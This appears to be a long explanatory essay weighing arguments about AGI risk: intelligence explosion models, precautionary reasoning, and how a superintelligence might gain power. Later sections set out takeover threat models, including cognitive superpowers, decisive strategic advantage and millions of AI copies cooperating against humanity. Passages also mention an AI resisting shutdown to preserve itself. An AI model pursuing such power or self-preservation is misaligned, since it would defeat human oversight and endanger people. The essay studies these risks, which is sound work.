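A calculation with invented numbers shows why he is right about the evidence. If you give a claim a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, then find evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the probability rises to only about 2%. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the resulting probability is still too low to justify believing the claim. How much evidence you need depends heavily on the prior, though, and people disagree about that too. The same evidence would raise a prior of 1 in 10 to about 69%.

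Thorstad's point has a limit, because people can have good reason to act on a possible catastrophe even when they shouldn't believe it will happen. Few people would board a plane with the same 2% chance of crashing, even though it would almost certainly land safely.

### Why a small chance may be enough

Chalmers wrote that if there is "even a small chance" of an intelligence explosion, we would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether we can influence the outcome for the better. He meant the chance of an intelligence explosion, which might turn out well, not the chance of catastrophe. He also asked only that people think about the problem. Having a few people do so takes almost no resources, so even a small chance of an enormous event justifies it.

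In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that companies are racing to build AI smarter than people, while nobody knows how to make such a system behave as its developers intend. Since the worst outcome is extinction, he wants very strong evidence of safety before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He doesn't think we can wait until the danger is certain, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place. If all countries and companies could cooperate perfectly, he says, they could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating an uncontrolled AGI.

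Bengio and Thorstad are mostly answering different questions, although they seem to put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Thorstad asks what to believe, while Bengio asks what to do when we don't know what to believe. Someone could consistently doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen and still insist that companies prepare for one.

We can write down the basic case for precaution as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, r the fraction of the risk that a precaution would remove, and C the cost of the precaution. If we care only about average results, the precaution is worth taking when

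p × r × L > C

Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of bursting and killing 2,000 people. A warning siren that would save half of them would save ten lives on average, which is well worth the price of a siren. The same risk might not justify moving the whole town.

A demonstration that AGI is feasible raises p, so it strengthens the case for precaution even if we learn nothing new about the dangers. But the case depends on r as well as p and L, because a precaution must also work. If one careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, r might be zero or negative, and the precaution would not be justified. Bengio knows that companies and countries compete, which is why he wants treaties as well as technical research.

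Precautions can also have serious downsides. Bengio accepts that slowing down might mean finding a cure for cancer later, and thinks the delay is worth accepting to avoid a risk of everyone dying. Whether he is right depends on how large the risk is and how much the delay would reduce it. His case goes beyond bare possibility, because he also argues that an AI that wanted to preserve itself would have a reason to stop people turning it off, and that companies have often put profit before safety. These are versions of the linking premises, and for a precautionary argument they need only be plausible enough to make p worth worrying about.

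### Could a tiny probability justify anything?

If L is large enough, p × r × L will be large however small p is. Suppose a stranger says that he will use magic to kill a thousand trillion people on other planets unless you give him your wallet. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, and by the formula you should hand over the wallet, which can't be right. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, and critics of AI safety sometimes suspect that the case for worrying about extinction has the same flaw.

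Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer a similar objection. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. This is close to Hansson's test of alternative causes. In the same way, paying the stranger might be what sets off his magic.

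This answer works only if the two risks are exactly equal. With a thousand trillion lives at stake, if we had even a very slight reason to believe the stranger, one risk would outweigh the other. We could decide to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, but then a government could ignore a thousand separate risks that together came to nearly one in a thousand. There is no generally accepted solution.

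The case for taking AGI seriously need not be a Pascal's mugging, in which an enormous stake is used to justify acting on a tiny probability. If the probability of catastrophe is a few per cent, preparing for it is as reasonable as insuring a house, which is far less likely to burn down in any given year. If the probability is one in a trillion, the critics are right to be suspicious. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't justify a precaution by itself, and anyone who dismisses a precaution as a Pascal's mugging needs to show first that the probability is tiny.

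### Would an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the surrounding air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air, until the whole atmosphere had burned. His colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea at once. The writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, another physicist, told Robert Oppenheimer that all work on the bomb should stop if there were even the slightest chance of this.

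Physicists could not tell whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere from the physics that showed it would explode, so they had to do a separate calculation. A bomb depends on how uranium or plutonium nuclei split, whereas a fire in the air would depend on how nitrogen nuclei fuse and how quickly hot air loses energy. Physicists had persuasive reasons for thinking the atmosphere safe before they tested the first bomb in July 1945, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in an August 1946 report.

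The fire could spread only if the heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation. The three physicists estimated both rates over a range of temperatures, and wherever they didn't know a number, they chose one that made the fire more likely to spread. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so in one version of the calculation they assumed the nuclei reacted whenever they collided. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains". The margin narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could have produced them.

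Even so, they allowed for a remote chance that the air would burn in some less simple way, and called further work "highly desirable". Teller had written in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to set off such a reaction. One way would be to explode a 20-million-megaton bomb in an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as real oceans have.

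The case is a good model for separating the claim that AGI is possible from the claim that it would be catastrophic. The bomb was feasible and the feared catastrophe was conceivable, but it took separate evidence to show that the bomb would not cause the catastrophe. The case also shows that people can take a possible catastrophe seriously without abandoning the project, if they can investigate the danger first.

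The Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a poor guide to how easily anyone could settle the question for AGI. The physicists could list the nuclear reactions that mattered and calculate the energy each would release. Nobody has equations that predict what goals an AI will have or how much power people will give it. The physicists could also make the worst assumption at each step and still find that the air would not burn. For AGI, the result ranges from extinction under the worst assumptions to paradise under the best, so this method does not settle the question.

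Nitrogen also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, while an AI might not. An explosion is over in moments, but AGI would be many systems that people would keep changing and using for new purposes. Even for the bomb, the calculation covered only part of the danger. Teller wrote in the same letter that the danger of a hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour, not physics.

### When an argument turns out to be wrong

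A calculation can be wrong. In 1954 designers from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, expected a test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. They had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the test released 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues worked out how the chance of such mistakes should affect our estimates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that some argument about it is sound. Then

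P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. An expert's report gives only P(X|A). Suppose this is one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

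These figures are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Yet experts sometimes offer far smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions that the physicist Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to believe any human argument is that reliable.

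For example, some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars or planets we see. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would have given a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the physicists had overlooked an observation selection effect, because only planets that survive have anyone to study the evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this mistake and found that the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

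Ord and colleagues mainly discussed arguments that a disaster is very unlikely, though they note that doubts about an argument should also lower an extremely high estimate. The formula also applies to an argument *for* catastrophe. Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that Bostrom's argument about superintelligence is sound, a 50% chance of catastrophe from AGI if it is, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Your overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6, or 23%. If a critic then convinces you that the argument fails, your estimate should drop to 5%, which is still far from zero.

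Whether the 5% is justified depends on which premise the critic has refuted and how many of the other routes to catastrophe rely on it. If the critic has shown only that there will be no intelligence explosion, the risks from misuse and from handing over important institutions remain. If the critic has shown that people will always be able to switch a dangerous AI off in time, very little risk remains by any route.

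Not knowing P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument for it is flawed, is no reason to set it at 50%. If you find a mistake in someone's argument that the world will end next Tuesday, you should go back to thinking that the world will almost certainly survive.

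## From human-level AI to superintelligence

Bostrom's argument for catastrophe depends on a machine that far surpasses people, but a proof that AGI is possible shows only that a machine could match them. Chalmers gets from human-level AI to superintelligence with two of the premises in his argument. The *extension premise* is that AI at the level of an average human will lead to AI beyond the level of any human, and the *amplification premise* is that this will lead to superintelligence. He allows decades for each step, though he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable.

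### Improving on the first AGI

Chalmers bases the extension premise on the fact that programmers can improve almost any program soon after writing it. If AGI comes from machine learning, people can refine the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, and if it comes from simulated evolution, they can keep the simulation running. Making brain emulations more accurate would not make them cleverer, but Chalmers argues that emulations would still help people find a better method. Researchers could run emulated scientists at high speed or in large groups, and could study them to learn how thinking works.

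Chalmers doubts the objections that human intelligence is the highest possible and that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop at our own level. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit.

A machine that learns only by imitating people may never surpass them. AI companies partly avoid this problem by having a computer check the machine's answers during training, so that the machine can learn from its own successes. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that much recent progress has relied on this kind of training, and that performance may level off in subjects where computers can't check the answers. The extension premise could therefore be true of programming but false of diplomacy, because a computer can test whether a program runs but not whether a peace treaty will last.

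### Gains that feed on themselves

The amplification premise rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, the machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. The nth machine is then 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent as the people who started the process, and the forty-ninth is the first to be more than 100 times as intelligent. Chalmers uses 100 times human intelligence as an example of superintelligence.

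The result is completely different if the gains shrink. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then a 2.5% gain, and so on. Then

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and no number of generations will produce a machine more than about 21% above the starting point. A much gentler decline also stops the explosion. If each gain is nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence levels off at about 2.65 times the human level.

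The AI researcher Drew McDermott similarly objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes such a series by definition, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it improves on its predecessor by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection but leaves open whether anyone or anything will be able to build the next generation. Chalmers accepts that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper focused on it.

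His own evidence for the thesis compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their ability to design things was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. He also doubts that the example is about intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

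A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". One flaw is that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Another is that the human brain limits how much any pupil can learn. Good's argument has the same form, so although designing AI may differ in both respects, we need evidence about AI to show that it does.

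An explosion might also happen in an ability such as programming while the abilities people worry about, such as skill at warfare, improve more slowly. Chalmers's argument requires only some ability that helps a system build others with more of the same ability. If programming ability grew 10% per generation, it would increase 100-fold in 49 generations. If a 100-fold gain in warfare skill required a 1,000-fold gain in programming, it would take 73 generations. If the two abilities were unrelated, gains in programming would never improve skill at warfare. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are related to make any explosion an interesting one, but he regards this as an open question.

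He thinks the most likely defeater is that somebody decides to stop building more intelligent machines. The machines themselves might decide this, if they are intelligent enough to realise that creating a successor is not in their interests. A machine with goals of its own would have the same reason to fear a more powerful successor as we have to fear the machine.

### Could any mind be beyond ours?

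The physicist David Deutsch accepts that AGI is possible but denies that any mind could be qualitatively beyond ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he compares minds to computers. An ordinary computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that a more powerful one can. Deutsch argues that people are universal in a similar way, because a being that can create explanations can in principle understand anything that can be understood. On his view, a machine might think faster and remember more than we do, but it could not have ideas that are beyond us in the way that algebra is beyond a mouse.

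If Deutsch is right, people can build AGI but not a superintelligence as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. However, his claim that minds are universal is a conjecture, unlike Turing's proof that a single machine can run any program. Chalmers admits he has no "knockdown argument" that superintelligence is possible either, but he would be extremely surprised if evolution had come close to exhausting the possibilities.

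Speed alone might also be enough to make a machine dangerous. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours. A chess player who could find the right move in an hour can still lose with only five minutes to play. Deutsch's view counts against the possibility of a machine whose plans we could never understand, but we might understand a faster machine's plans only after it had carried them out.

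### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom tried to work out how quickly AI might pass from roughly human level to superintelligence. He proposed that

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Intelligence therefore rises quickly when skilled designers put a lot of effort into a system that is easy to improve.

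To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that a system's contribution to its own design grows in proportion to its intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, falls as 1/I, so that each improvement makes the next one easier. He supposed that the system would double in capacity every 18 months before it began to contribute much to its own design. He based this pace on advances in software and on Moore's law, which says that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

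We can recover these figures by assuming that the human designers and the machine contribute equally at the start. With t in months and I = 1 at the beginning, the solution is

I(t) = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

After a year, the machine's intelligence is still less than four times its starting level. It reaches a thousand times that level less than a day before the 18-month mark, when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. Mathematicians call this kind of growth, which would reach infinity at a definite time, *hyperbolic*.

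The result depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes. The table below shows the result when we change only that assumption.

| What happens to recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Type of growth | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| It falls in proportion, as Bostrom assumed | Hyperbolic | Just under 18 months |
| It stays constant | Exponential | About 13 years |
| It rises in proportion | Nearly linear | About 2,100 years |

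Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance would fall was that computers had improved exponentially with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research effort. Thorstad also denies that doubling a computer's capacity doubles its intelligence. He concludes that history suggests recalcitrance rises, in which case Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

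Bostrom gave more specific reasons to expect easy progress. The first brain emulation would probably leave room for quick improvements, and a machine could also improve by running on better hardware or by absorbing the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these suggestions plausible but thinks the gains would be limited. He says humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped us only up to a point. This comparison is a little unfair, since no single person has read more than a tiny part of it.

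Bostrom also suggested that programmers might be one insight away from superintelligence, or that a machine might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad says that these suggestions only restate the hope of an intelligence explosion, because they describe ways it could happen without giving evidence that it will.

### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict an explosion, but he also gives reasons to expect that growth would slow. One is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this problem,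 because the remaining discoveries would be just as hard to make.

Growth can also run into bottlenecks. Suppose that nine-tenths of the time an AI project takes goes on tasks that machines can speed up, and one-tenth on tasks that they cannot. Even if the machines did their share instantly, the slow tenth would remain, so the project could go at most ten times as fast. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast, then

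overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the part that takes 90% of a project's time becomes ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 5.3 times as fast. Improving hardware is especially likely to cause delays, because people have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity.

Physical limits could also hold back progress. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes the chips harder to cool. Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics limit intelligence, but sees little reason to think that human brains are near the limit. Such a limit would block Bostrom's argument only if it were below superintelligence. Ord points out that progress might stop well short of any physical limit, for example because neural networks are not the best way to build a mind, or because nobody has the data to teach a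 machine certain skills.

Thorstad's last objection is that enormous increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power came with only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

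The evidence from games depends on the scale we use. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Ord observes that the same progress in computer chess is linear if we measure it by ratings and exponential if we measure it by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has shown that either scale is the right one for intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it is also a problem for Chalmers's, because a "10% gain in intelligence" has no clear meaning until we choose a scale. Chalmers accepts that his argument almost certainly fails on some scales. He needs it to work on a scale where 100 times human intelligence is what people would ordinarily call superintelligence.

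### How growth can explode as ideas get harder to find

Diminishing returns do not always prevent explosive growth. If the people fishing in Thorstad's pond spent the profits from each catch on more boats, they could catch more every day even as the remaining fish became harder to catch.

Ord explains how this could happen in AI research, using an equation that economists developed to describe technological progress. Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers. Then

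rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The number λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The number β is greater than 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers never changes, technology grows more slowly than exponentially, as Thorstad would expect.

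Now suppose that AI systems can do the research as well as people, and let A be the efficiency with which they use computers. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same machines. If C is the amount of computing power, then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent of A is greater than 1 and growth is hyperbolic. Ideas still get harder to find, but the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

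The figures for Moore's law, which Thorstad uses as evidence against an explosion, may be compatible with one if AI does the research. Chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, growing about 3 million-fold, while research effort rose only 18-fold. In the equation, this would make β only about a fifth of λ. If research effort had grown in proportion to chip capacity, as it might when the researchers are programs running on the chips, it would have far outpaced the growing difficulty of the research. This rough calculation ignores the time it takes to build factories, and more computing power may still add little intelligence, as Thorstad points out.

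Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) made a related argument about the whole economy in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Companies can't manufacture more human workers, but they could use the profits from AI workers to build more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but did not think high confidence was justified.

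Ord points out that his version of the equation describes an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. A million mediocre physicists might never have come up with relativity. But AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so he treats the model as roughly a lower bound on what might happen.

### The time each generation takes

These equations treat progress as continuous, but AI improves in steps. People or machines have to design, train and test a new model before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, even a minute, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount of intelligence, so intelligence can't become infinite by that date, however fast it grows.

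Growth reaches infinity at a definite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But the forty-ninth would have to take about a fifth of a microsecond, and building a chip factory takes far longer than that.

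Shortening each generation matters more than increasing its gains. If generation n takes 1/n years, the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, is infinite, so even huge gains in each generation would not produce infinite intelligence by any fixed date. If generation n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and intelligence would become infinite within that time even if each generation added only 1/n.

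Some improvements to AI take much longer than others. Ord estimates that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades and that designing a better training process takes months, while a model can change the software around it in seconds. The fastest changes affect only a small part of an AI system, so he expects them to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too. He thinks progress during an intelligence explosion could plausibly accelerate as AI took over the research, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

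This makes Bostrom's scenario of growth towards infinity in 18 months very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against superintelligence. If each generation took a month, 49 steady gains of 10% would take about four years. Even if a bottleneck limited the speed-up to ten times, the change could still be drastic. Ord notes that progress at ten times the human rate would fit a decade of advances into each year, leaving little time for safety research or new laws to catch up.

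*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent criticism from philosophers, comes to a similar conclusion. It argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improving AI systems could credibly change quickly in ways that matter for safety. That seems the most reasonable reading of the arguments on both sides. Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that keeps accelerating through many orders of magnitude, and the consequence claim can be true without such growth. A slower rise would still make catastrophe less likely, because rivals and governments would have more time to respond.

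### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which was still hypothetical when Good and Chalmers wrote about it. In 2024, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published results from a study's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems had effectively mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that public tests like this one can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

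In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered some of that evidence, including an index of how much of the company's research and development its AI model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of the work Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close human direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

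The rise in the share of the work from less than 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but it does not show how much faster the work became. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in an August 2026 report on the risks of its models that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. That month, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, Mint reports.

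The formula for bottlenecks helps explain how both findings can be true. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real calculation is more complicated, because tasks vary in length and Claude also helps with the tasks it doesn't lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a real bottleneck of this kind, in which human reviewers could not keep up as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic could remove the delay by letting AI review the code too, but people would then have less control over what the AI was building.

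These figures are a company's measurements of itself, based on Slack messages and other internal records. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures. Other companies may be automating their research at a different pace.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers three futures possible: progress may stall, AI may make companies vastly more productive while people stay in charge, or AI may begin to improve itself without human help. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no sign of progress levelling off. That is weak evidence, since growth that will later level off can look exponential until it begins to slow. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model that used past growth in the world's population to predict that the population would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion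 by 2100.

Not seeing a twofold speed-up is also weak evidence that an explosion will never happen. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle the question without strong assumptions about how growth will continue. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be extremely fast, but if the pattern continued, it would never reach infinity in a finite time. Slow growth could also speed up later if machines removed the bottleneck holding it back. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long each generation takes, since a sharp fall in that time would be one sign that people had less time left to respond.

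## Whether intelligence would give AI the power to cause catastrophe

An AI far more intelligent than people might still lack the power to do them much harm, just as a prisoner can be cleverer than every guard but unable to open the cell door.

Bostrom thinks humans came to dominate other animals through a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of their brains, so he expects a further gain in intelligence to bring another large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group guide to his book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection that a much larger increase in brain size had already happened before humans appeared and had brought no such power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing a human to a human facing a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse, since elephants are much cleverer than mice but do not rule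 them.

The link between intelligence and power also looks weak among people, as Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, an advantage far too small to let them take over the world. Money, allies, social standing and other people's trust also bring power, and an AI might have none of them. Grace doubts the objection that people are too alike in intelligence for such comparisons to reveal much about a superintelligence. The best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which may be as large as the gap between an amateur and someone who moves the pieces at random.

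### Superpowers and decisive advantages

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. A skill counts as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of the world combined. An AI could be the best hacker on Earth and still lack the hacking superpower if the world's security experts, working together with their own AI tools, could keep it out. One superpower might be enough to acquire the others. For example, an AI that was superb at AI research but had no social skills could design them for itself.

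An AI with superpowers might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for world domination. It could then form a *singleton*, a single agency that makes decisions for the whole world and can solve all major global coordination problems (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). A singleton could be benevolent or murderous, depending on its goals.

Whether one project could get so far ahead depends partly on how fast AI improves. In the past, the leaders in a new technology have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of their rivals. Suppose two AI projects follow Bostrom's model of explosive growth, with one a month behind the other. When the leader's AI reaches 1,000 times its starting intelligence, the rival's will have reached only about 25 times. If both AIs instead double in intelligence every 18 months, the leader will never be more than about 4%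 ahead. So Thorstad's objections to explosive growth also count against the idea that one AI would quickly overpower all the others.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a contribution to Grace's guide, gives another reason to doubt that one project would dominate. New technologies usually spread, because a small group that invents something useful gains more by selling it than by hoarding it. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, a jump he thinks is conceivable but unlikely. A project that spent $100 billion would need only about a hundredfold gain.

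One reader objected that the team would not have to outproduce the world if it could overpower the armies or steal what others made. Christiano replied that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the reverse. This is reassuring only if governments notice in time and are strong enough to act.

Another reader pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards had conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others answered that the Spaniards had many local allies and carried diseases to which the local people had no immunity. An AI might find human allies too, so the example still suggests that a small force can defeat a large one. But the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so the conquests are poor evidence that greater intelligence leads to victory.

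### The argument from copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. People take about twenty years to raise and educate, but a company that has trained one human-level AI can make as many copies as its computers can run.

He estimates the number of copies from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses the brain as a guide to how much computing human-level AI would need. Training the AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations in total, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

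10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

10¹⁶ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million years

The company could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training took a year, the computers used for it could run all 300 million copies at once. If it took three months, they could run four times as many.

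The result depends on both assumptions. Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and replacing only that figure with hers would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He says that using her central estimates throughout would give more copies than his own figures do, but would also put human-level AI later than around 2036, the date he has in mind.

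The cost of training could also be an obstacle. According to *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply by a self-described non-specialist, training with 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of the world's annual output. No company could have paid that, so the argument depends on computing becoming much cheaper or AI needing less of it. Once trained, though, a copy could work day and night for a year for only about $32,000 at the same prices.

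Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a more recent estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a future model whose developers could run millions of copies on the computers used to train it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. He adds that the copies might have to wait for the physical world or other software to respond.

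Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow beyond the first few hundred million. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions. He thinks we should worry about AIs without bodies for the same reason we should worry about a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

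The comparison assumes that the copies are all on the same side, and Karnofsky puts aside the question of why they would be. As Grace notes, AI could be more capable in total than all of humanity without any AI having a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control different copies. A hundred million copies working for rival banks, armies and hospitals would not be a single force. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power would protect us from one dangerous AI among many, but says it would not protect us from AIs that cooperated against us. The argument from copies therefore depends heavily on the AIs' goals.

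Managing so many copies could also be difficult. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* imagines a manager at a trading firm who suddenly has a million new employees. Someone has to decide what each of them should do, in what order, and who reports to whom. The paper still finds an AI takeover plausible, and it allows that AIs might supervise one another and that scientific research might be easy to divide up. A smaller, better organised group might be more dangerous than 300 million poorly coordinated copies.

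### What thinking can't do by itself

Grace contrasts Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from overseas. Bob is more powerful because his society has accumulated knowledge for thousands of years and has banks, factories and the internet. Grace concludes that a machine with merely human intelligence and none of these advantages would be nearly powerless.

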